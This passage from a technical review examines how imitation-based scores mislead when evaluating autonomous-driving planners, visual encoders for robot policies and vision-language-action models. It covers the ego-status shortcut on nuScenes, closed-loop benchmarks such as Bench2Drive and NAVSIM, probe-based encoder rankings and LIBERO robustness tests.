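| Recent path and acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30% |
| Recent path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 | 0.23% |
| All of these and the turn command | 0.29 | 0.19% |
| VAD-Base (cameras, ego status and turn command) | 0.37 | 0.14% |

The full network's error was about 20% lower than VAD-Base's. VAD-Base had the lower collision rate, but only by two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues also found that the collision check was unreliable. It divides the ground into half-metre squares, and at that resolution about 2% of the human drivers' paths overlap an obstacle, though none of the cars hit anything.

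The turn command is derived from the same recorded path that the network has to predict. It is "left" or "right" if the car moves more than two metres to that side during the next three seconds of the recording, and "straight" otherwise. A navigation system could supply something similar on a real drive, but it couldn't detect that the driver was about to swing two metres to the left. VAD, UniAD and ST-P3 receive the same command, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair to them. Without the command, the blind network's error was 0.35 metres, still slightly lower than that of VAD-Base with it.

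Li and colleagues raised the separate objection that the recent path also comes from the human driver, whereas a system controlling the car would have only the path it had produced itself. Their version, Ego-MLP, drops the recent path and keeps the velocity, acceleration, rate of turn and command. It averaged 0.35 metres, the same as the Baidu network with different inputs.

Zhai and colleagues call their network "an impractical toy", but it shows that a system can achieve an error of 0.37 metres on this test without representing its surroundings. That score therefore can't establish whether VAD represents its surroundings. To find out, researchers had to experiment on VAD itself.

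### Why ego status is nearly enough

Li and colleagues found that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. Predicting that it will continue straight at its current speed gives an average error of 0.83 metres.

Including the car's acceleration in the prediction removes much of the remaining error. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking steadily at 1 metre per second squared covers 25.5 metres in three seconds. Predicting from speed alone gives 30 metres, which is 4.5 metres too far, while including the braking gives the exact distance. Like the brake lamp in the earlier example of causal confusion, the braking also lets a network copy the driver's reaction without detecting its cause.

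A planner that uses only ego status cannot predict a reaction that has not yet begun, such as braking for a child who is about to step off the kerb. Those moments are rare, so an average hides them. If a planner is off by 0.25 metres in 99 samples and by 5 metres in the hundredth, its average error is 0.30 metres, which would still beat VAD-Base even though the bad sample could be the only one in which seeing the road mattered.

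### Planners that have cameras

Ego status reaches UniAD and VAD by two routes. It can go directly into the planner, which the developers state openly. It can also enter earlier, in the encoder that combines the camera images into a view of the scene from above, and Li and colleagues found that comparisons between systems had overlooked this second route. They retrained versions of both systems with the routes closed, and scored everything by VAD's averaging:

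| System | No ego status | In the encoder only | In the encoder and the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.66 m | 0.46 m |
| VAD-Base | 1.25 m | 0.72 m | 0.37 m |

The 1.03 metres here matches UniAD's published figure only by coincidence. Both systems need ego status in the planner to come near Ego-MLP's 0.35 metres. But removing ego status from the encoder hardly affects perception. The encoder that both systems use scored 41.6 on a standard measure of object detection with ego status and 41.3 without it.

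The researchers then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, which reduced its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road to zero.

| | VAD with ego status | VAD without ego status |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.37 m | 1.25 m |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 4.33 m |

When VAD had ego status, removing its images increased its planning error by nine centimetres. The right-hand column is an important control because it shows that the same design plans from the images when it has nothing easier to use. In the left-hand column, the representation contains information about other cars and the road, since VAD's detection and mapping modules can read it out, but the planner makes little use of it on these recordings.

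The images did prevent some planned collisions, though the average distance from the human's path barely reflected this. When the images went blank, the share of planned paths that hit something within three seconds rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or about 28 more of the 5,119 samples.

Changing the speed input had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues kept the images unchanged but set VAD's speed input to zero. VAD's average error rose from 0.37 to 6.16 metres, because it planned to stay almost still while the recorded car drove off. Halving the speed gave an error of 3.19 metres, and raising it by half gave 3.20. The error grows in proportion to the false change in speed, as we would expect if the planner mostly multiplies speed by time.

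Sensitivity to speed is reasonable in itself, since where a car will be in three seconds depends on how fast it is going. The result is worrying because VAD followed the false speed reading even though the images contradicted it. A version of VAD trained on images without ego status had an error of 1.25 metres, so the images contain enough information to do far better than 6.16.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with their own implementation of VAD in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*. Setting the velocity to zero raised its error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, an increase of more than 800%. The paper proposes a rival design, AdaptiveAD, which makes one plan with ego status and one from a view of the scene that excludes it, then combines the two. AdaptiveAD's error rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres in the same test. Tang and colleagues describe this as markedly greater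 resilience. The increase is smaller in metres, but it is still about 770% in relative terms, so AdaptiveAD still depends heavily on its speed input.

### When a better map makes the score worse

If imitation error measured how well a system perceived the road, teaching it about the road should reduce the error. Li and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple planner that predicts a path from camera images without ego status. They also trained it to map the lanes and road edges, and measured how often its planned path crossed a kerb or other road boundary.

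| | Without map task | With map task |
|---|---|---|
| Average L2 error | 0.55 m | 0.96 m |
| Average collision rate | 0.59% | 0.89% |
| Paths crossing a road boundary | 4.26% | 2.60% |
| Collision rate on turns | 2.25% | 0.78% |

The planner that had learned to map the road did clearly worse on the two usual scores, but it left the road less often, and its planned paths on turns had about a third as many collisions. Turns make up only 13% of the test samples, so they have little effect on the average. Li and colleagues suggest that lane information may even interfere with driving straight ahead. This remains a guess, because training one network on two tasks can also make it worse at either one for other reasons.

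The boundary measure separates planners that the other scores rate as equal. Ego-MLP crosses a boundary on 2.93% of its paths, compared with 1.72% for the released version of UniAD and 8.62% for driving straight ahead. But a planner can also score well by keeping the car still, since a stationary car cannot leave the road. VAD had its best result in any condition, crossing a boundary on only 1.23% of paths, when it operated as if the car were stationary.

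UniAD's developers faced a similar trade-off with the collision rate. After the network predicts a path, a separate program can move the path away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised boundary crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Letting the planner drive

Researchers had reason to distrust recorded tests well before nuScenes became the standard. According to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (Kim and Kong, 2026), Codevilla and colleagues cautioned in 2018 that offline results for vision-based driving models may not be enough to explain how the models actually drive.

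The direct remedy is a closed-loop test. In Bench2Drive, introduced in 2024, a system drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes cover 44 kinds of interaction with other road users, who react to what the system does. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

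Tang and colleagues' VAD, which came within 61 centimetres of the human path on nuScenes, succeeded on 16.9% of these routes. They also repeated their velocity test here. Setting the speed input to zero reduced VAD's driving score from 44 to 15. Halving the input reduced it only to 41, although the same change had multiplied the error on nuScenes by five. So the distance from a recorded path can also exaggerate a problem, perhaps because a car can drive more slowly than the human did and still drive acceptably.

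Closed-loop tests take hours per system, and their results vary from run to run. Success in a simulator also leaves open whether a system can interpret real streets. NAVSIM, another benchmark from 2024, is a compromise. It uses real recordings and asks for a four-second path, but instead of measuring the distance to the human's path it checks what would happen if the car followed the planned one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its score:

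PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time margin before any collision, C comfort and EP progress along the route. Each runs from 0 to 1. A path that is perfect except for a progress of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92. If the same path leaves the road, DAC becomes 0 and so does the score. A planner that ignores the road's edge can therefore score 0 even when its path is only half a metre from the human's. Other road users still follow their recorded movements, so the test can't show whether they would have braked if the car cut in front of them.

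### How well recorded scores predict driving

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch compared published systems' scores on recorded driving with their closed-loop scores. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

The comparison between distance from the human path and driving score covered seven systems. Since a lower distance is better, a useful measure should have a correlation with the driving score near −1. The reported correlation is −0.36, but the seven published pairs of numbers give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure is distinguishable from no correlation. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt had a higher error, 0.92 metres, and the best driving score.

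NAVSIM's score, PDMS, did much better. Eight of the 15 systems in the study had both a PDMS and a Bench2Drive driving score, and the correlation between the two was 0.90.

| System | PDMS | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
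| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

Three of the 28 pairs of systems change order between the two scores. DriveSuprim leads on NAVSIM but comes second to SparseDriveV2 in the simulator, and SafeDrive drops from third place to fifth, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Among the components of PDMS, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83) and avoiding collisions the lowest (0.45). All eight systems avoid at-fault collisions on at least 97.8% of NAVSIM's samples, so their scores on that component can differ only slightly.

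Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to caution. It has the best safety components of the eight systems, and they argue that Bench2Drive penalizes it for driving too slowly. But they also describe two scoring protocols for the benchmark, and the one they used for these systems reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct it from the driving score. Timeouts might still explain part of the drop. Chance might too, because the same system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and SafeDrive is seven behind Hydra-NeXt.

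Eight systems are a small sample. They also differ in size, sensors and training data, and systems that are better engineered overall would tend to do well on both benchmarks, even if one score did little to predict the other among equally well-engineered systems. The correlation is good evidence that NAVSIM can separate strong systems from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can correctly rank two strong ones.

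Imitation error can still be informative when comparing networks of the same design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop loss fell within a single family of networks. The relationship did not hold across different designs. The reason may be that networks of one design, trained on the same kind of data, use much the same cues, so a lower loss probably means that a network uses them better. A difference in loss between a network with cameras and one without can't be interpreted so simply, because the two have different cues available.

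Developers still report the old score. *ExploreVLA* (April 2026) gives its distance from the human path under both methods of averaging, and notes that nuScenes lacks well-established closed-loop metrics. *PrismAD* (July 2026) adds results on a subset of turning scenes and on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop crash test. Guan, Liu and colleagues' survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (August 2026), recommends reporting recorded, simulated and rare-event results separately, and treats a low error on recordings as a measure of "imitation fidelity".

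### Judging a detector by its effect on a plan

Imitation can also be used to measure perception. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed grading object detectors, which find cars and pedestrians and draw boxes around them, by how much their errors would change a driving plan. Ordinary detection scores count a missed car as an error whether it is directly ahead or parked on the far side of a junction.

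It works in four steps:

1. Train a planner to predict human drivers' paths from a map and the positions of surrounding objects, then freeze it.
2. Give it the true positions, as human annotators marked them, and record the probability it assigns to each place the car might go.
3. Give it the detector's output for the same scene and record the probabilities again.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

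The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) weighted by p, where p is the probability given the true objects and q is the probability given the detected ones. It is zero when the detector's errors leave the plan unchanged.

Suppose a planner chooses only between braking and driving on, and gives braking a probability of 0.9 when a pedestrian is ahead. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability of braking falls to 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind and the probability falls only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. An ordinary score might be the same for both misses, but the divergence is several hundred times larger for the first.

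Philion, Kar and Fidler's method is a sounder use of imitation than the nuScenes planning test, because only the detector's output varies. The car's speed can't make up for a missed pedestrian, since the planner is given the same speed both times. But the grade depends on the planner. If the planner behaved like VAD with ego status, whose planned path hardly changed when the cameras went blank, nearly every detector would receive an excellent grade, including one that detected nothing. Even with a planner that responds to objects, a detector gets no credit for finding those that human drivers had no need to react to in the recordings.

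## Ranking visual encoders by how well robots copy demonstrations

Philion, Kar and Fidler froze a planner and compared detectors by their effect on its plans. Robotics researchers more often freeze the encoder. They train a new policy on top of each candidate encoder by behavioural cloning, let the robot attempt some tasks, and rank the encoders by success rate. This avoids the main weakness of the nuScenes planning test, because the score comes from rollouts rather than the distance to a recorded action. But the success rate depends on both the encoder and the policy, and finding out how much the encoder contributes takes further experiments.

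### The R3M protocol

A clear version of the method comes from Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*. R3M is an encoder that they trained on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video in which people cook, assemble things and go about their day. Training gave similar codes to frames close together in time, and made the codes useful for matching a clip to its written description. To find out whether the result helps a robot, they did the following:

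1. Freeze the encoder F.
2. Turn each camera image I into a code z = F(I), and append the robot's joint readings p, such as the positions and velocities of its joints.
3. Train a policy π with two layers to reduce the squared difference between π(z, p) and the demonstrator's action.
4. Let the policy attempt the task after every 1,000 of the 20,000 training steps, and keep the best success rate.
5. Repeat this with three random starting points, several camera positions and three numbers of demonstrations, and average the results.
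6. Do the same with every other encoder.

The comparison covered 12 simulated tasks, including opening a microwave, hammering a nail and turning a pen in a robot hand. Robots succeeded about 62% of the time with R3M, over 10 percentage points more than with CLIP (an encoder trained to match images with captions) and over 20 points more than with an encoder trained from scratch on the demonstrations. In a real flat, with 20 demonstrations per task, a robot arm succeeded in 56% of its 50 attempts with R3M and 24% with CLIP.

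The protocol works best when two encoders differ in only one respect. Nair and colleagues trained a second encoder on the same Ego4D frames with an older method, MoCo, which doesn't use the order of the frames or the descriptions. This encoder reached 42% on the kitchen tasks, compared with 53% for R3M. The video was the same, so the training method must account for the difference.

Keeping the best of 20 evaluations inflates the scores. If a policy succeeded exactly half the time throughout training and each evaluation consisted of 50 attempts, the best of the 20 results would average about 63% by chance alone. This affects every encoder, so the ranking should mostly stay the same. But the inflation shrinks as the true success rate approaches 0 or 100%, so the gaps between encoders are less trustworthy than their order.

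The joint readings also affect what the score measures. They already tell the policy where the arm is, so representing the arm well does little to raise an encoder's score. If the arm's position were enough to predict the next movement, the readings could also have the same effect as ego status had in the driving test. Nair and colleagues limited this effect by varying things the readings don't reveal, such as the position of the target object.

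### How much depends on everything else

Chen and colleagues had already found that simpler changes to training could match the benefit of a better encoder. They tested five methods of training an encoder on ten simulated tasks. They also tested a policy that used none of these methods but learned from randomly altered copies of the images, a technique called augmentation. On a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run, plain behavioural cloning scored 617, cloning with augmentation scored 690, and the best of the five methods scored 687. Across the tasks, the five methods beat plain cloning, but augmentation alone gave about the same benefit. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders, meaning that the robot's training could adjust them, so the result doesn't carry over directly to frozen encoders. But it does mean that we can learn little from a gain over "training from scratch" until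 we know how carefully the researchers tuned that baseline.

Hu, Wang and colleagues gave a related warning about pretrained encoders in the title of a 2023 paper, which ends "Not All Policy Learning Methods Are Created Equal". R3M's ranking has changed between studies. In Nair and colleagues' experiments on MetaWorld, a set of simulated table-top tasks, it did better than every other encoder tested, including a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of encoder on MetaWorld again in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. Averaging their task-by-task results over the five tasks that Nair and colleagues had used gives about 53% for R3M and 69% for the ImageNet network.

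The two studies differed in several ways. Dong and colleagues used smaller versions of both networks, 50 demonstrations per task instead of 5 to 25, and a single policy for all 50 MetaWorld tasks. They also used a different type of policy, a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. Nobody has shown which difference reversed the order of the encoders, but neither study is evidence that one encoder generally represents table tops better than the other.

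*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of these dependencies, comparing 20 encoders on 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Twelve tasks come from RoboCasa-GR1, in which a humanoid with a camera in its head moves things around a kitchen, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. The other twelve come from RoboTwin, in which two arms with grippers use cameras at the head and both wrists, with 500 demonstrations per task. The policy has at least about 140 million adjustable weights, whereas R3M's protocol used a two-layer policy.

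Modern encoders divide an image into small squares, called patches, and compute a list of numbers for each. Many protocols average these lists into one before passing it to the policy, which can remove information about where objects are. For example, if 1 marks the patch containing a cup in a row of four, a cup on the left gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and a cup on the right gives (0, 0, 0, 1). Both average to 0.25, so the policy receives the same input whichever way it should reach. Averaging loses less information in real encoders, because the numbers for a patch usually carry some information about its position. Even so, it removed most of the success of the two encoders that Liang and colleagues tested this way, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Meta trained on large image collections without labels.

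| Change to the set-up | Encoder | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the patches | DINOv2 | RoboCasa | 32.28% | 9.94% |
| Average the patches | DINOv3 | RoboCasa | 31.22% | 6.44% |
| Add joint readings | DINOv2 | RoboCasa | 32.28% | 35.25% |
| Remove 32 learned inputs from the policy | DINOv2 | RoboCasa | 32.28% | 27.78% |
| Remove 32 learned inputs from the policy | DINOv3 | RoboCasa | 31.22% | 23.50% |
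| Read layer 16 instead of the last layer | Qwen3-VL | RoboCasa | 19.56% | 30.22% |
| Fine-tune the encoder | VGGT-Ω | RoboTwin | 50.00% | 76.06% |
| Fine-tune the encoder | DINOv2 | RoboTwin | 49.39% | 51.61% |

DINOv2's patches held enough information for three times as many successes as the policy achieved when they were averaged, so a test using only averaged patches might have led someone to conclude that DINOv2 represents a kitchen badly. The choice of layer can matter too. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, came fourteenth of the 20 encoders on RoboCasa when its last layer was used. With its sixteenth layer instead, it would have come fifth if the other encoders' results had stayed the same. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that an encoder lacks the information, since the policy may be using the wrong features from it.

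Fine-tuning also changes the comparison. On RoboTwin, VGGT-Ω, which learned to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, was nearly level with DINOv2 when both were frozen and 24 points ahead when both were fine-tuned. Dong and colleagues' results show fine-tuning reversing the order of two encoders on MetaWorld. Frozen CLIP succeeded 56% of the time and a frozen ImageNet network of the same type 65%, but after fine-tuning CLIP reached 77% and the ImageNet network 68%. A frozen test can't measure how easily training can improve an encoder, which is a useful property.

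The ranking can also depend on the number of demonstrations. When Liang and colleagues went from 50 to 500 demonstrations per RoboTwin task, the encoder SigLIP2 gained 35 points and overtook DINOv3. Joint readings had much less effect here, adding between 0.4 and 3 points for the two encoders tested and leaving their order unchanged.

The rankings on the two sets of tasks, RoboTwin and RoboCasa, agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.43). DepthVLM, a relative of Qwen3-VL trained to estimate distances, came first on RoboTwin and sixteenth on RoboCasa. The two sets differ in robot, cameras, tasks and number of demonstrations, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered.

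Small gaps within one ranking may also be due to chance, because most results come from a single training run per encoder. When Liang and colleagues trained DINOv2's RoboCasa policy three times, success ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%, and their main ranking uses the highest figure. The next four encoders in that ranking are within four points of DINOv2. Larger gaps are more dependable. DINOv2 beat CLIP by more than 20 points on both sets of tasks. On a physical two-armed robot, with 300 attempts each, DINOv2 succeeded 50% of the time and CLIP 17%.

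### Predicting the ranking with a probe

Training and testing a policy for every encoder is slow. Dong and colleagues needed about 30 hours to do it for one small network on MetaWorld, so they looked for a faster measure that would give the same ranking. Their best candidate was how much of the environment's state a probe could recover from each frozen encoder, which they could measure because a simulator provides the exact state. This measure bears directly on whether success at imitation depends on representing the environment.

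Their probe is a single linear layer. It estimates each object's position, orientation, size and material from the average of the encoder's outputs inside a box drawn around that object. It estimates the robot's joint angles, the gripper's position and the type of lighting from the average over the whole image. Probing takes four minutes for the same network. Because the researchers supply the boxes, the probe doesn't test whether an encoder can find an object.

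To combine these results, they rescale each one so that the worst encoder in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average over all parts of the state. If three encoders identify materials correctly 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, they get 0, 0.5 and 1. Accuracies of 10%, 11% and 12% would give the same scores. The measure can show that one encoder preserves more of the state than another, but a high score doesn't mean that the encoder represents the environment well.

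Dong and colleagues compared nine encoders on four benchmarks: MetaWorld, a single-armed version of RoboCasa, and two sets of tasks from SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to resemble real robot set-ups. They trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task and gave each policy 100 attempts. People supplied the demonstrations for RoboCasa, and programs generated the rest. The program used for SimplerEnv succeeded in only about 60% of its own attempts.

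They judged each measure by its Pearson correlation with success, which is 1 when success rises with the measure in a straight line, and by its rank violation score. When a measure puts two encoders in the wrong order, the size of the violation is the difference between their success rates. The score is the average of each encoder's worst violation. If a measure swaps two encoders that succeed 60% and 55% of the time, and correctly ranks a third last, the worst violations are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and the score is 0.033.

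| Measure | Average correlation with success | Average rank violation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the simulator's state | 0.753 | 0.035 |
| Success after five demonstrations per task | 0.347 | 0.068 |
| Recognizing ImageNet photographs | −0.020 | 0.141 |
| Outlining objects | −0.042 | 0.105 |
| Preferring shape to texture | −0.069 | 0.093 |
| Estimating depth | −0.071 | 0.096 |
| Action error after five demonstrations per task | −0.294 | 0.089 |

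State decoding did best on average by both standards. It even predicted success better than a small-scale version of the imitation test, in which each policy learned from five demonstrations per task and had five attempts. The small number of attempts can't fully explain the small test's weaker predictions. With 50 or 100 attempts per task, its correlation rose to 0.885 on MetaWorld, above the 0.691 for state decoding, but its average over the four benchmarks stayed at about 0.33. So an encoder's rank with five demonstrations can be a poor guide to its rank with 50. Some tasks may also have produced too few successes to compare encoders well. On two RoboCasa tasks, no encoder's success rate exceeded 4% even with 50 demonstrations.

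With only nine encoders, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.04 to 0.93. The four benchmarks are not four independent confirmations, because they all use the same encoders.

### Does imitation error predict success?

The −0.294 for action error is hard to interpret. A smaller error is better, so if Dong and colleagues correlated the raw error with success, the negative value means that encoders with smaller errors tended to succeed more often. If they first reversed the sign so that higher meant better, it means the opposite. They say they reverse squared errors in their state score, but in the appendix they describe action error only as the mean squared error on held-out data and don't mention reversing it. The figure for depth, which is also an error, has the same problem.

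The rank violation score doesn't resolve this question. It counts a violation whenever the measure and the success rate order two encoders differently. Because a lower error is better, a raw error that ranked the encoders perfectly would reverse the order of every pair and get the worst possible score. The 0.089 for action error could therefore be misleading.

Reversing the sign of action error's correlation with success would turn −0.294 into 0.294, still far below state decoding's 0.753, and state decoding would still have the higher correlation on each of the four benchmarks. In a separate comparison on a physical robot, action error's correlation with success was +0.347. If Dong and colleagues used the same sign convention both times, a smaller error went with more success in one setting and less in the other. However, the errors in the simulated comparison came from policies trained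 on only five demonstrations per task, so we can't infer from them how well a fully trained policy's error would predict its success.

### Does decoding the state explain the success?

A correlation between state decoding and success doesn't show that policies use the decoded facts, because encoders that are better in some other way might do well on both. Dong and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. When they fine-tuned five encoders on MetaWorld to also predict the simulator's state, success rose for all five, by 2.8 to 7.2 points. This suggests that learning about the state helps a robot act, although an additional training target can also help in less specific ways, such as by making it harder for a network to memorize the demonstrations.

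The results for individual parts of the state make it harder to say which facts matter. Leaving object position out of the state score raised its correlation with success on MetaWorld from 0.69 to 0.73, though the rank violation got slightly worse. The correlation should have weakened if robots succeed because an encoder preserves the position of objects. Orientation and joint angles predicted success best on MetaWorld, but position and size did on RoboCasa. The full state predicted success fairly well on every benchmark, perhaps because it includes something relevant to each. But on one SimplerEnv benchmark it overrated an encoder called MAE, which was best at decoding the position and size of objects but poor at decoding the parts that correlated with success there.

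Liang and colleagues tried a wider range of measures on more encoders. One of their probes uses two images taken 16 time steps apart to predict the movement the robot was commanded to make. Another reads the robot's joints from one image, and a third estimates an object's position. Each correlation below is between a probe's error and the success rate, so a value near −1 means that lower error closely tracks higher success. The table omits Qwen3-VL and the two models derived from it.

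| What the probe predicts | RoboCasa, one policy per task | RoboCasa, shared policy | RoboTwin, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded movement, from two images | −0.38 | −0.47 | −0.75 |
| Commanded movement, from one image | −0.42 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| The robot's joints | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.62 |
| Position of an object | not measured | not measured | −0.54 |

Liang and colleagues tested about 25 measures on each set of tasks, so a few would look good by chance. After they corrected for this, only the −0.75 in the table remained statistically significant. That result may not show that encoders capture motion, because the probe predicts the difference between the robot's present and commanded positions, and an encoder that shows where the joints are now already supplies part of the answer. The second image lowered the error for every frozen encoder but barely changed their ranking.

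Choosing an encoder by even the best of these measures was risky. Suppose a laboratory had trained policies only for five encoders picked using the movement probe. On RoboTwin, its best policy would have succeeded 53.2% of the time, close to the 53.7% achieved with the best encoder overall. On RoboCasa with one policy per task, its best result would have been 32.6%, compared with 43.2% for the best encoder overall. Picking five encoders at random would have given 36.3% on average. Liang and colleagues conclude that no measure they tried can replace rollouts.

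Scores on ordinary vision tests did not predict robot performance either. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 at outlining objects in photographs and at matching points between images of the same object, but with networks of the same size, its success rate on RoboTwin was 19 to 22 percentage points lower.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Dong and colleagues conclude that "the better a model understands the world, the better it can act in it". Liang and colleagues are much more cautious, but they didn't repeat the test.

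| | Dong and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 9 | 20 |
| Robots | One arm | Two arms |
| Cameras | Outside the robot | On the robot |
| What the policy receives | A pooled code for each image | Every patch |
| Demonstrations per task | 50 | 500 or 1,000 |
| What the probe reads | Most of the simulator's state | The joints, a movement or one object's position |

In all the studies, robots tended to do better with encoders from which a probe could read more. The strength of this relationship varied between studies, though the small samples could explain much of the variation. For the readout of joints on RoboTwin, the 95% interval runs from −0.87 to −0.17, which is compatible with a relationship as strong as Dong and colleagues found. A probe of joints alone should also predict robots' success less well than one that covers objects, joints and lighting.

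The two studies differ more on the practical question of choosing an encoder. A rank violation of 0.035 means that an encoder's worst misranking involved, on average, a gap of only 3.5 percentage points in success rate, so Dong and colleagues had good reason to recommend their measure for choosing encoders on those benchmarks. On RoboCasa, the best encoder on Liang and colleagues' shortlist from the movement probe scored 4 points below the best overall with a shared policy and 11 points below with one policy per task. With a shortlist from the joint probe, the gap was less than 1 point with a shared policy but still 11 with separate policies. Finding out whether the full state measure avoids these mistakes would require running it on RoboCasa.

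Fine-tuning shows most clearly that a robot can get better at a task while its encoder gets worse at recording where things are. Liang and colleagues repeated their probes on five encoders that had been fine-tuned during the robot's training on RoboTwin. All five gave higher success rates, and both the commanded movement and the robot's joints became easier to read from them. For four of the five, the object's position became harder to read. We should expect this if training on demonstrations preserves the information the action depends on and loses other information. The evidence is limited, because the object probe covered four tasks and used only the first image from the head camera, while the policy also had the wrist cameras.

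This kind of ranking supports claims about how useful encoders are. If robots succeed far more often with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and everything else is the same, then DINOv2 gives that policy more of what it needs for those tasks, in a form it can use. The claim holds only for the range of tasks, cameras, layers and numbers of demonstrations that have been tested. Nair and colleagues note that the best encoder for imitation may not be the best for a robot that learns by trial and error, which they did not test. An encoder can also rank first without being good enough. VGGT-Ω led the RoboCasa ranking with a shared policy, but robots using it failed almost two attempts in three.

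## Robot models that pass a benchmark and fail when the scene changes

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it by behavioural cloning on robot demonstrations. They hope the model's knowledge of objects and words will help the robot handle things that weren't in the demonstrations.

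*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models, including OpenVLA, which has a typical design. Two encoders turn the image into codes, and a language model with about seven billion weights processes them together with the instruction. Its developers divided each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 steps, so the model can predict a movement the way it would predict the next word of a text. They trained it on more than 970,000 recordings of robots. Later models such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0 output continuous movements instead, and some also receive an image from a camera on the robot's wrist.

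Developers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The usual test has 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 attempts per task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of attempts. LIBERO is closed-loop, unlike the nuScenes planning test, but a model can still pass it while using very little information about the scene.

### Why a score above 95% can mean little

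*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice. If a bottle of salad dressing always stands in nearly the same place, a policy can learn to reach for that place regardless of where the bottle is.

A policy may also learn to ignore its instruction. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) notes that LIBERO typically has one task per layout, so the image alone shows what to do. If V is the image, L the instruction and A the action, the instruction adds I(A;L|V) bits of information about the action. This is zero when the scene determines the task, so a policy can ignore the instruction without raising its training loss. If a scene had k equally common tasks, the instruction could supply up to log₂ k bits,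 or about 3.3 bits for ten tasks. A policy that ignored it could then succeed at most 1/k of the time on average.

### Changing one thing at a time

In October 2025, Fei and colleagues altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of their ten models. The last column shows the average fall across all ten, in percentage points.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST | Average fall |
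|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 | |
| Position or angle of the main camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 62 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 60 |
| Blur or fog in the images | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 40 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 25 |
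| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 23 |

Fei and colleagues summarize this as a drop from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera or the arm's starting pose. That describes π0 well, but OpenVLA-OFT still scored 60% and 37%. Some of the changes were also larger than "modest" suggests. The camera could move to twice its original distance, or between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene. The arm's joints moved by 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians.

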